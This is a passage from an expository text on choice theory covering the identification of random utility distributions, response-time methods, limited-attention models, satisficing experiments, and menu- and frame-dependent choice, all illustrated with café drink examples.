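Even so, some choice data fit only one distribution. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) shows that a distribution is unique exactly when no two rankings with positive probability allow the swap just described. If all customers put tea first and water last and disagree only about coffee and juice, no swap is possible and the observer can recover the distribution. An observer who has found one distribution that fits can check whether it is unique by comparing its rankings in pairs.

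Softmax fails this check whenever there are four or more options, because it gives every ranking some probability. If the customer likes four drinks equally, softmax gives each of the 24 rankings a probability of 1/24. We could move all the probability from the first population's two rankings to the second population's two, raising those to 1/12 each, without changing any of her choice frequencies. The softmax frequencies therefore also fit customers whose taste in hot drinks helps predict their taste in cold ones.

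An observer could instead restrict which rankings may occur. But as the number of options grows, the share of all rankings that an identified model can allow falls rapidly towards zero, according to *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2025).

A milder restriction limits which rankings may occur together. In the *single-crossing* model of Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Jay Lu (2017), the observer first orders the options, for instance by price. The customers' rankings must then fit in a line along which the preference between any two drinks changes at most once, from the cheaper to the more expensive. At most one distribution of rankings that meets this condition fits any given data. But Turansick shows that, in Fishburn's example, which distribution fits depends on the order the observer chose. If tea costs more than coffee and juice more than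 water, only the first population fits an ordering by price, because the customers who choose tea over coffee also choose juice over water. If the observer orders the drinks by sweetness instead, and the coffee is sweeter than the tea, only the second population fits.

*Branching-independent random utility model* (Suleymanov, 2024) assumes the opposite, that such tastes are unrelated. Among customers who rank the same options at the top, the order of those options must be independent of the order of the rest. For Fishburn's frequencies, this gives each of the four rankings a probability of one quarter. Every set of choice frequencies that fits random utility fits exactly one distribution of this kind, so the assumption never worsens the fit, and choice frequencies can never show that it is false. It gives observers a standard way to describe the data, but it doesn't show that tea lovers have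 no particular taste for juice.

To learn how the tastes go together, the observer needs to see several choices made with the same ranking. If each customer picked a hot drink and then a cold one on the same visit, the first population would always pair tea with juice and the second never would. Ordinary choice frequencies don't show these pairings because they are tallied separately for each menu. Dutta and colleagues proved in 2026 that data they call random binary choice paths uniquely identify the distribution of rankings.

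### Varying tastes for lotteries

Choices between lotteries can also reveal whether people who like one option tend to like another. Suppose all customers like tea best and water least, with utilities of 1 and 0. Coffee is worth 0.3 to half of them and 0.7 to the other half. Juice is also worth 0.3 to half and 0.7 to half, but the observer doesn't know whether the same people value both at 0.7.

One scratch card gives each drink with probability 25%. A second raises the probabilities of coffee and juice by 10 percentage points each, and lowers those of tea by 8 and water by 12. An expected-utility maximiser prefers the second card if 0.1 × (u(coffee) + u(juice)) is greater than 0.08, so the two utilities must add up to more than 0.8. If the same people like both coffee and juice, the sum is 0.6 for half the customers and 1.4 for the rest, so half choose the second card. If the people who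 like coffee dislike juice and vice versa, the sum is 1 for everyone, so they all choose it.

The observer can find the distribution of any weighted sum of the two utilities by varying the percentages. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, these distributions together determine the joint distribution of the two utilities. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) uses this argument to give a short proof of a 2006 theorem by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Under this theorem, choice frequencies among lotteries fit at most one distribution of preferences if every possible preference satisfies expected utility.

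Many people violate expected utility in experiments, so Lin asks how far the assumption can be relaxed when prizes are sums of money and everyone prefers more. Uniqueness still holds under *disappointment aversion*, which adds one number, β, to a person's utilities (unrelated to the β in softmax). When β is positive, prizes better than the lottery's overall value count for less. With β = 1, a coin toss between prizes worth 1 and 0 has an overall value of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Choice frequencies reveal the joint distribution of β and the utilities, so the observer can tell whether people who dislike disappointment also tend to value the middle prizes highly.

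But uniqueness fails for the broader class of *betweenness* preferences, which require only that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. Lin takes two people who agree on which lotteries are exactly as good as the middle of three prizes, and swaps their rankings of the lotteries worse than that prize. The swap doesn't change the population's choice frequencies, as in Fishburn's example.

The result is more surprising for *weighted expected utility*, a model in which each prize has both a utility and a weight that multiplies its probability. The distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. Lin leaves open why uniqueness fails with four. The number of parameters doesn't explain it, since Lu proved uniqueness in 2021 for a model of choice under unknown odds that has infinitely many parameters.

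Relying on expected utility to get a unique answer can also mislead. In *Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2020) constructs a population whose members disagree about which prizes are best. None of them maximises expected utility, but their combined choice frequencies fit random expected utility perfectly. An observer would therefore recover a unique distribution of utilities that describes nobody in the population.

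### What response times add

If a customer takes tea over coffee on 60% of visits, she ranks tea higher on those visits. Coffee could still have the higher average utility, because she might want it much more strongly on the other 40%. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) points out that without an assumption about the noise, one can infer nothing from choice frequencies about which option has the higher average utility.

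In an example from the 2018 version of their paper, an agent chooses between $1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. Her utility for x dollars is x^α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. She takes the sure dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the gamble's advantage can reach 2.31 units of utility, while the sure dollar's is at most 0.83. Averaged over all occasions, the gamble is better by about 0.05 units.

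Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the time each decision takes to detect such lopsidedness. They assume that the agent chooses faster when the difference in utility at that moment is larger, whichever option she takes, but the observer doesn't need to know how much faster. Psychologists have found this pattern in many tasks, from comparing numbers to picking favourite colours.

Suppose that, whatever deadline the observer sets, the customer has taken tea within it on at least as many visits as she has taken coffee. Since quick choices reflect large differences, it follows that for any size v, tea is better by more than v at least as often as coffee is. Adding up over all sizes, tea's average utility must be at least as high as coffee's. In symbols, if p is the probability that she takes tea, and F(t) is the share of choices of a drink that take no longer than t, the condition is

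p × F_tea(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_coffee(t) for every t.

If she takes tea on 60 visits out of 100 but coffee accounts for most of the choices made within a second, the condition fails and the observer can't draw a conclusion. The condition also fails in the gamble example, because the agent takes the sure dollar more often but all the fastest choices are for the gamble. In that case, the method avoids the wrong answer but doesn't find the right one.

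If the noise is also assumed to be symmetric around the average utility difference, response times can predict choices between options that the observer has never seen together. Suppose the customer usually takes tea over water and coffee over water. The observer finds the time by which she has taken tea on half of all her visits, including those on which she took water, and does the same for coffee. Because the noise is symmetric, the utility difference is at least as large as its average on half of all visits, so this time corresponds to the average difference. If the time is 1.2 seconds for tea and 2 seconds for coffee, tea is further above water than coffee is, so she prefers tea to coffee.

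Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used this method to correctly predict 81% of left-out choices between snacks. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) then applied it to two data sets of repeated choices between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of left-out choices, while standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a distribution for the noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%. The method lost this advantage in predicting choice frequencies, which requires the stronger assumption that the noise has the same distribution for every pair.

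These are good results for predicting choices, but they don't test the method's most general claim, because all the predictions assume symmetric noise. In the example with the sure dollar, that assumption would lead the observer to the wrong preference. The timing assumption can also fail: if the customer grabs coffee quickly out of habit or because it is at the top of the board, the observer will mistake her speed for a strong preference. Biases of this kind also affect surveys, and *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) proposes a way to measure them when response times are used to compare groups' preferences.

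## Agents who do not consider every option

The random utility model lets an agent's ranking change from one choice to the next, but it still assumes that she compares everything on the menu. Real shoppers often consider only some of the options. These form the shopper's *consideration set*, which observers rarely see. If nothing restricts this set, any choices fit any ranking, as the first section showed and the philosopher Daniel Hausman pointed out in 2008. One remedy is to restrict how consideration sets change from one menu to another.

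### Attention filters

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, proposed a weak restriction. Write Γ(S) for the agent's consideration set when the menu is S. Then Γ is an *attention filter* if

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

The condition is that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. This holds for a shopper who reads only the first page of search results, since deleting a result from page two leaves page one as it was. It also holds for someone who compares only the three cheapest suppliers, or who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting. If she had decided not to look at the juice, its removal gives her no reason to look at anything else, unless she learns something about the other drinks from it. The condition can fail when unnoticed options make others harder to notice. For example, wiping a drink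 she never read off a crowded board might make another one easier to spot.

Suppose the agent takes the best option she notices, and that she takes x from a menu but switches to something else when y is no longer available. The observer can reason as follows:

1. Her ranking hasn't changed and x is still available, so her consideration set must have changed.
2. Removing an unnoticed option can't change her consideration set, so she had noticed y.
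3. She noticed y but took x, so she prefers x to y.

The observer can also chain these inferences, because the agent's preference is transitive. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the observer can learn nothing more, since every ranking that agrees with these inferences fits the agent's choices.

The circular customer takes tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. Suppose she takes tea from the full menu. When coffee runs out, she switches to water, so she must have noticed the coffee, and she prefers tea to it. When water runs out, she still takes tea, so we learn nothing about water from that choice. The table gives two explanations of her choices.

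| Menu | She takes | What she notices if she ranks water, tea, coffee | What she notices if she ranks tea, coffee, water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, water | Tea | Tea and coffee | All three |
| Tea, coffee | Tea | Both | Both |
| Coffee, water | Coffee | Coffee | Both |
| Tea, water | Water | Both | Water |

Water could also rank between tea and coffee, so three of the six possible rankings fit her choices. No ranking would fit if the observer had assumed that she notices every option.

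With only three drinks, this model fits all 24 possible choice functions. Every inference ranks the drink she takes from the full menu above another drink, so the inferences can't conflict. With four drinks, they can conflict. Suppose she takes tea from tea, coffee and water, but water when there is no coffee. Suppose she also takes coffee from tea, coffee and juice, but juice when there is no tea. The first pair of choices implies that she prefers tea to coffee, and the second implies that she prefers coffee to tea, so no attention filter can explain all four choices.

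The method can also reveal a preference that seems to contradict the agent's choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a supermarket with two aisles. In a version with drinks, a shopper visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. Coffee and water go there whenever they are in stock. Tea and coffee come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and juice goes there only if there is space left. With all four in stock, she takes water. Without coffee, tea moves into the first aisle and she takes that. Without water as well, she takes juice. The first switch shows that she prefers water to coffee, and the second that she prefers tea to water, so she prefers tea to coffee. Yet she never takes tea when coffee is in stock, because tea is then not in the first aisle. An observer who assumed that she considers every drink in stock would rank coffee above tea. The welfare criterion of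 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which relies on choices without a model of how the agent makes them, would give the same ranking.

### Why consistent choices reveal nothing

Each of these inferences starts from a case where removing an option the agent didn't choose changes her choice. If her choices satisfy contraction consistency on every menu, there are no such cases, and the observer learns nothing about her preferences.

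To prove this, take any ranking and suppose that she notices only the option she chooses, so that Γ(S) contains just that option. It is then the best option she notices. Γ is also an attention filter, because removing an option x that she didn't notice leaves her consideration set unchanged. She didn't choose x, so by contraction consistency she makes the same choice without it. Every ranking therefore fits her choices, so a customer who takes tea whenever she can could still rank it last.

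This explanation doesn't work for the circular customer. If she had noticed only tea on the full menu, coffee running out couldn't have changed her choice.

Under this model, the observer learns most from the customers whose choices look least rational. With three drinks, the 6 choice functions that come from a ranking reveal nothing. Another 12, including all the circular ones, reveal one comparison. In the last 6, the customer chooses a drink from the full menu that they never choose from a pair, which reveals that this drink is better than both of the others.

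Masatlioglu and colleagues reply that ordinary revealed preference has the same problem. Consistent choices reveal a ranking only on the assumption that the agent notices every option, which her choices can't confirm.

### Requiring a comparison

A natural compromise is to assume that the agent notices at least some minimum number of options, *k*, or all of them if the menu has fewer than *k*. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, call this minimum an attention floor. With a floor of *k*, she considers everything on menus of up to *k* options, so ordinary inference works there. A floor of two means she always compares at least two options, so her choices from all the pairs reveal her whole ranking. It also rules out the circular customer, who must have overlooked an option in at least one pair.

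Choices from larger menus reveal less about preferences. Suppose a customer always considers at least two options and takes tea from a menu of tea, coffee and water. She prefers tea to coffee or tea to water, but the observer doesn't know which. If she also takes coffee from a menu of coffee and water, the observer can conclude that she prefers tea to water, either directly or because she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water.

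Freer and Nosratabadi applied this method to data from an experiment that Yuta Inoue and Koji Shirai had run with 113 students at Waseda University in Japan. Each student chose from 20 menus of two to eight payment plans. Each plan paid 2,400 yen in instalments over five months. There were ten plans in all, so a complete ranking would contain 45 pairwise comparisons. Freer and Nosratabadi also simulated people who chose at random, to see how easily each model would fit such choices.

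| Attention floor | Students who fit | Random choosers who fit | Average share of comparisons revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the basic model) | 100% | 96% | about 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| 8 (full attention) | 34% | 0% | 63% |

Under the basic model, the observer learns nothing about the preferences of 63% of the students. These include the roughly one third whose choices were fully consistent, and others whose inconsistencies were uninformative. A model in which every student considers at least two options fits almost as well and reveals at least five preference comparisons for each student.

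This is a good argument for the higher floor as a working assumption, but the 99% doesn't show that the students compared two plans each time. A student whose choices are fully consistent fits every floor, even if she noticed only one plan on each menu.

### Attention that varies from visit to visit

With an attention filter, the agent has the same consideration set every time she faces the same menu. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) allows the consideration set to vary at random while her ranking stays fixed. It assumes *monotonic attention*, which means that removing an option from the menu never lowers the probability of any consideration set that didn't include that option.

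Suppose a customer chooses tea on 50% of visits when an online shop has tea, coffee and water, but on only 15% when coffee is sold out. Every consideration set without coffee is at least as likely when coffee is sold out as when it is available, so she chooses tea without noticing coffee on at most 15% of visits when all three drinks are available. On at least 35% of those visits, then, she notices coffee and still chooses tea, so she prefers tea to coffee.

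These numbers come from an example in which she likes water best, then tea, then coffee. On half her visits she uses a tablet that shows only the first two results from a list of coffee, tea and water, in that order. She chooses tea, but when coffee sells out, water moves onto the screen and she chooses that. On her other visits she uses different devices or another search engine.

An observer who assumes a more specific model of attention could infer a badly wrong ranking here. In the *logit attention* model of Richard Brady and John Rehbeck, each possible consideration set has a fixed weight, and the probability that she considers a given set is its weight divided by the total weight of the sets the menu allows. This model fits her choice frequencies, but only if she ranks tea first, coffee second and water last, when water is in fact her favourite. An observer who assumes only monotonic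 attention learns that she prefers tea to coffee, but not where she ranks water.

Even this cautious inference requires a fixed ranking. The customer in the earlier example orders the café's special more often after the café adds a third drink, because she now asks the barista what kind of day it is. An observer who assumed monotonic attention would conclude that she prefers the special to the third drink, although the third drink is better on most days.

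Consistent choices don't help here either. Under monotonic attention, an observer can infer a preference only when removing one option makes the agent less likely to choose another, which never happens under random utility models such as softmax. If a softmax customer takes tea, coffee and water on 60%, 30% and 10% of visits, an observer who assumes only monotonic attention can therefore infer nothing about her ranking, while one who assumes softmax can measure even the gaps between her utilities.

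As with the attention floor, the observer can learn more by assuming that the agent often notices both options in a pair. Cattaneo and colleagues let the observer set a threshold, such as two-thirds, and infer that she prefers one option in a pair if she chooses it more often than that. With a threshold of two-thirds, this inference requires her to notice both options at least half as often as she notices either one alone, and with a threshold of one-half, at least as often.

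The customer in the first section, who prefers tea but notices it on only one visit in three, shows why the threshold matters. She always notices coffee, so she takes it on exactly two-thirds of her visits. She notices both drinks often enough to meet the condition for a threshold of two-thirds, but not for one-half. An observer using the one-half threshold would wrongly conclude that she prefers coffee, while an observer using two-thirds would draw no conclusion.

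Different assumptions about attention can also lead to different inferences from the same data. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an agent notices each option at least as often on a smaller menu as on a larger one. Suppose a customer takes coffee on 30% of visits when the menu offers coffee, tea and water, but on only 10% when water has run out. Under monotonic attention, the observer infers that she prefers coffee to water. Under attention overload, she must have noticed coffee on at least 30% of visits with the full menu, and therefore on at least 30% of visits without water. Since she takes coffee on only 10% of the visits without water, she notices it but takes tea on at least 20%, and the observer infers that she prefers tea to coffee.

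If the choices come from many people, both their rankings and their attention may differ. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) extends monotonic attention to this case. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) tests several such models on 12,297 choices made online by 2,135 people. People had to solve a small task to understand each option, and the experimenters varied the task's difficulty while keeping the options the same. They also included a default that was worse than the other options but took no effort to understand, which helped them estimate how often people had considered nothing else.

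When Aguiar and colleagues combined the data from all three levels of difficulty, random utility failed but logit attention with varied preferences did not, even when they required the same mix of preferences at every level. Using the logit attention model, they estimate that limited attention led 24% of people to choose a worse option at the highest difficulty, 17% at the middle one and 4% at the lowest. These percentages depend on the logit form, which gave the wrong ranking in the online shop. But the experiment supports the general idea that the tasks changed what people considered rather than what they wanted.

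### What price changes can show

*Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (Allen 2024) studies people whose attention may be related to their tastes but doesn't depend on prices. If the observed prices vary only within limits, someone who never notices tea can't be distinguished from someone who dislikes it too much to buy it at any of those prices. Models with full and limited attention therefore fit the same data and give the same range of predictions for a new price.

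They also imply the same gain to customers from a price cut. Suppose the café lowers the price of tea from $3 to $2, and the share of customers who buy it rises steadily from 40% to 60% as the price falls. The 40% who would have bought it anyway each save a dollar. The new buyers gain between nothing and a dollar, or 50 cents on average. Across all customers, the average gain is 50 cents. Customers who don't notice tea gain nothing, just like those who notice it and don't want it, so the observer doesn't need to tell them apart.

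Suppose the café instead puts up a sign that makes everyone notice the tea. If the other 40% had already seen it and didn't want it, the sign is worth nothing to them. If they had overlooked it, they might like it slightly or love it, and we can't tell which from their past choices. Allen proves that the average gain could be any amount from zero up. This range is the same whatever the choice frequencies, unless the share who buy tea comes arbitrarily close to 100% at some observed prices, in which case everyone must already notice the tea and the sign has no value.

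An economist can use ordinary sales data to value a discount, but not to value an information campaign. The discount calculation fails if the lower price itself attracts attention, as a sale sticker might. To bound the campaign's value, the economist needs further assumptions or data, such as data on advertising that affects what people notice but not what they like.

### Satisficing and records of search

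One explanation for limited attention is *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's 1955 proposal that people examine options one by one and take the first that is good enough. Final choices alone can't identify such a person's preferences. If the search order can change between occasions, any choices are consistent with satisficing, because whatever she took may have been good enough and come first. If the order never changes, her choices look perfectly rational. A customer who finds both tea and coffee acceptable, and always reads coffee first, takes coffee whenever both are available. An observer would conclude that she prefers coffee, even if she would enjoy tea more.

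Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, suggested also recording what people would choose at each moment during their search, and worked out which records fit a sequential search. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, then ran the experiment with students at New York University. Each option was a sum of money written in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so students had to do some arithmetic to find out what it was worth. They chose from 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven operations in each.

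In the ordinary version, where only the final choice counted, students missed the best option 38% of the time. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time and lost $7.12 on average.

In the *choice-process* version, students started with an option worth $0 and could switch to another whenever they liked. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes, which it revealed only at the end, and students received the option they had selected at that moment. They therefore had an incentive to switch as soon as they found a better option. This version covered 76 students and 1,066 menus.

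If students understand each option before moving on, every switch should be to a larger sum. For 68 of the 76 students, switches fitted this pattern better than at least 95% of simulated random sequences did. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the amount at which these students stopped searching. With three operations per option, it was $9.54 for menus of 10 and $15.54 for menus of 40. With seven operations, it was $6.36 and $10.84. Students stopped above the relevant amount and continued below it in about 86% of decisions with the easier options and 78% with the harder ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. The higher amounts for longer menus don't fit Caplin and colleagues' optimal search model, in which the stopping point depends on the cost of search but not on the number of options.

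Suppose a student switches from $7 to $12 and stops, although the menu also contains $20. An observer who saw only her final choice and assumed she had considered every option would wrongly infer that she prefers $12 to $20. The record of her switch shows only that she prefers $12 to $7. This record also helps to distinguish inattention from miscalculation. Caplin and colleagues considered whether students might have examined every option and miscalculated. That would require large errors, which are hard to reconcile with how rarely students switched to a smaller sum.

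The record omits options that a student examined but never selected, and the method may change how people search. Students have less reason to keep searching as the two minutes pass, because further search becomes less likely to affect their payment. With 40 of the harder options, they missed the best one 81% of the time, compared with 65% in the ordinary version.

Eye-tracking can partly show which options a person considered. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found that people were good at choosing the best of the items they saw, but that an item's value did not affect whether they looked at it early. People also looked more often at certain parts of the display. If a person considered everything she looked at, an observer with her eye-tracking record can treat those items as her menu and apply ordinary revealed preference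 analysis.

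## Choices that depend on the menu or the frame

An agent who notices every option may still choose differently when the other options change, or when someone presents the same options in another way. Suppose the café sells a plain coffee for $2 and a fine one for $5. Researchers have described several effects that could change how many customers buy the fine one:

- *Attraction*, or the decoy effect: the café adds a coffee at $6 that is slightly worse than the fine one. Hardly anyone buys it, but more customers now choose the fine coffee.
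- *Compromise*: the café adds a rare coffee at $9. The $5 coffee is now the middle option, and more customers choose it.
- *Default*: more customers have the fine coffee if it comes with the breakfast unless they ask for the plain one.
- *Order*: more customers choose the fine coffee when it is at the top of the board.

Attraction and compromise effects conflict with random utility, under which adding an option can't make customers more likely to choose an existing one. Defaults and the order of options can change a customer's choice while the menu stays the same, so a choice function, which gives one choice for each menu, can't even describe a customer who responds to them.

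Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. It now looks less robust than Masatlioglu and colleagues judged in 2012, when they called it well documented and cited work on gambles, political candidates, job candidates and medical decisions. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that the effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink, or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of a number for its quality.

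Defaults can have large effects on choices. In an online experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. 42% agreed when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. An observer who saw only the group whose default was not to donate would have badly underestimated how many people were willing.

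### The diner and the guest

Some choices that depend on the menu are sensible. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) retells an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957). A diner takes chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but takes steak when it also offers frog's legs. This violates contraction consistency, because she stops choosing steak when the restaurant removes frog's legs, a dish she didn't choose.

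The diner switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are on the menu because she takes them as a sign of a good kitchen. Suppose chicken has a utility of 6 for her from any kitchen, while steak has a utility of 10 from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one. If she thinks the kitchen has a 50% chance of being good, steak has an expected utility of 5, so she takes the chicken. If frog's legs raise that chance to 90%, the expected utility of steak rises to 9 and she takes it, even though her utility function hasn't changed.

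An observer who treats every departure from a single ranking as a mistake would misjudge a diner whose ranking depends on the menu. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, gives an example with ten main dishes. Diners prefer dishes that are hard to cook if frog's legs are on the menu and easy ones otherwise, and they occasionally make errors. The best single ranking explains only 47% of their choices, but two rankings explain 93%.

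Amartya Sen's example is a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake.

| Slices on the plate | She takes |
|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | Medium |
| Large, medium | Medium |
| Large, small | Small |
| Medium, small | Small |

A person might take a medium slice of cake over a small one when a large slice is also on the plate, but take the small one when there is no large slice. She may love cake but not want to look greedy.

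Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish these two kinds of case. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu. The menu only gives her information about it. The guest cares about not taking the largest slice, and which slice is largest depends on what else is on the plate. The extra data that would help an observer therefore differ between the two cases. Once the diner knows how good the kitchen is, seeing frog's legs on the menu should stop affecting her choice. More information about the cake wouldn't change the guest's choice, but letting her choose in private might.

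### Can choices contradict each other?

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued from such examples that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

Gekker (2002) explains the argument in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice* by comparing choices with statements. "It is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other whatever the speaker wants. But when a diner takes chicken from one menu and steak from another, her choices conflict only if we assume that she has an aim, such as eating the dish she likes better, and that the dishes are the same on both occasions.

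Gekker also reports two replies by the economist Kaushik Basu. One is that any axiom with explanatory power must be falsifiable, so Sen's examples may show only that this axiom sometimes fails. Such failures matter more if they are common, and Basu suspects that they are common in political economy.

Basu's other reply goes further than Sen's argument. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Basu supposes that the acquaintance offers only tea, but takes a packet of cocaine out of his bag while repeating the invitation. The guest now goes home, although the menu has not changed. If the same menu can lead to different choices, there is no choice function to test for consistency.

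Sen's argument leaves the axioms useful to an observer but makes violations harder to interpret. Contraction consistency jointly tests the assumptions that the agent has a stable ranking and that the descriptions of the options include everything she cares about. A violation shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

An observer can misread an agent's preferences even when the agent's choices satisfy contraction consistency. A guest who always takes the smallest slice to appear modest satisfies the axiom, but an observer would conclude that she likes small slices best. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that if a description of the options leaves out motives or conventions, the observer should correct it whether or not the choices violate the axiom.

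### Describing the options more finely

An obvious repair is to treat steak at a restaurant that serves frog's legs and steak at one that doesn't as different options. The diner's choices then fit a single ranking, with chicken between the two.

The trouble with including the whole menu in each drink's description is that some utility function then fits any pattern of choices. At the café, the full menu contains three options, such as "tea when coffee and water are available", and each of the three pairs contains two, which makes nine in all. If we assign a utility of 1 to the four options the customer chooses, one from each menu, and 0 to the other five, maximising this function reproduces her choices. The same construction works for all 24 choice functions, including the circular ones.

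Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that violating the consistency axioms becomes logically impossible when each option's description includes the menu it was offered on. Contraction consistency compares choices of the same option from a larger and a smaller menu, and under this description no option belongs to two menus. The utility function also predicts nothing about a menu the observer hasn't seen. A customer can never choose between "tea when coffee is available" and "tea when water is available", so an observer can't learn from her choices which she prefers. Including her whole past in the description, as in "coffee after a week of coffee", causes the same problems.

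A more limited redescription can still have content. For the guest, suppose we record only whether a slice is the largest on the plate. Her choices then fit one ranking:

1. a medium slice that isn't the largest;
2. a small slice that isn't the largest;
3. any slice that is the largest.

This ranking could turn out to be wrong, because it implies that she won't take the small slice if the host offers her an enormous one, a medium one and a small one. If we had included the whole menu in the description, her earlier choices would have implied nothing about which of these three slices she would take.

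Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this into a general method. For each option, the observer states which differences between menus matter. If none do, the result is the ordinary theory of choice, and if all of them do, every choice function fits. Counting more differences never makes consistent choices inconsistent, so the observer can't use the quality of the fit to decide when to stop adding them. In their framework, the observer has to decide which differences matter using something other than the choices.

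Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed keeping the original descriptions and removing the options that manners forbid. Suppose the guest may not take the largest slice. When the plate holds all three slices, she can choose only the medium or the small one, and she takes the medium. When it holds just those two, she can take only the small one. An observer can infer from her choices that she prefers the medium slice to the small one, but not how much she would like the large one.

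Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people don't always obey norms such as not taking the last piece of fruit. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango from the tray but leave the last pear. Treating forbidden options as unavailable rules out this trade-off.

### Which differences may count

Philosophers call the same problem the *reindividuation* of outcomes. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović credits John Broome with pointing out that redescribing outcomes can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.

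In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because it would be cowardly to turn the mountains down. His preferences form a circle unless staying at home after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. With that distinction, he ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

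In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome treats two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, Maurice is consistent. The café customer's circular preferences are harder to defend, because she would have to give a reason why tea is better when the alternative is coffee than when it is water.

This restores some content to the axioms, but whoever applies the rule must judge which reasons are good. Broome used this point against *moderate Humeanism*, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If coherence has content only after someone has ruled out some preferences as unreasonable, then rationality requires more than coherence. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the Humean view, arguing that standard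 decision theory already assumes that the representation of a decision problem captures everything relevant.

Broome's rule is better suited to judging whether an agent is reasonable than to finding out what she values. Suppose a superstitious guest refuses any slice that would leave an even number on the plate. Few people would think this a good reason, so under the rule, taking a slice is the same option whether it leaves an even or an odd number, and her choices count as inconsistent. An observer who wants to predict her choices needs to treat these as different options.

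### Choice with frames

Economists often want to treat a feature of the situation as irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, even though it affects the choice. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, call observable information of this kind a *frame*. An example is which option is the default. In their model, choice depends on the pair (*A*, *f*), where *A* is the menu and *f* is the frame, instead of on the menu alone.

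Suppose a customer values tea at 10, coffee at 9 and water at 3. One of the three comes with her breakfast, and she asks for a different drink only if she values it more than 2 points higher. She keeps tea or coffee if either is the default, but switches to tea if the default is water.

If we ignore the defaults, we know only that she sometimes takes tea and sometimes coffee. Those are exactly the drinks that no other drink beats by more than 2. Salant and Rubinstein work out when a single relation can summarize choices in this way, meaning that the options an agent chooses from a menu under at least one frame are those that nothing else on the menu beats according to that relation.

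They also show that the summary loses information that economic models need. In this example, it loses the best evidence about her ranking, which is that she takes tea when water is the default and neither tea nor coffee has an advantage. To use this evidence, the observer has to know the default on each occasion and assume that a water default doesn't favour either tea or coffee.

### Comparisons that no frame reverses

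Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without deciding which frame shows the agent's true preference. Roughly, they call *x* *unambiguously chosen over* *y*, written *x P\* y*, if the agent never chooses *y* when *x* is available. The customer with the breakfast defaults never takes water when she could have tea or coffee, so both rank above water. She sometimes chooses coffee over tea and sometimes tea over coffee, so the criterion doesn't rank those two.

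The relation *P\** has no cycles if the observer has seen the right menus. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above water and water above tea. When all three are on the menu, she must choose one, but each ranks below another available option, which under *P\** means she never chooses it. According to Bernheim and Rangel, *P\** is also the most discerning welfare criterion that never overrules choice.

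*P\** can still leave two options unranked. The circular customer never takes coffee when tea is available, or water when coffee is available, so *P\** ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water. But she takes tea from the full menu and water when only tea and water are available, so *P\** ranks neither tea nor water above the other.

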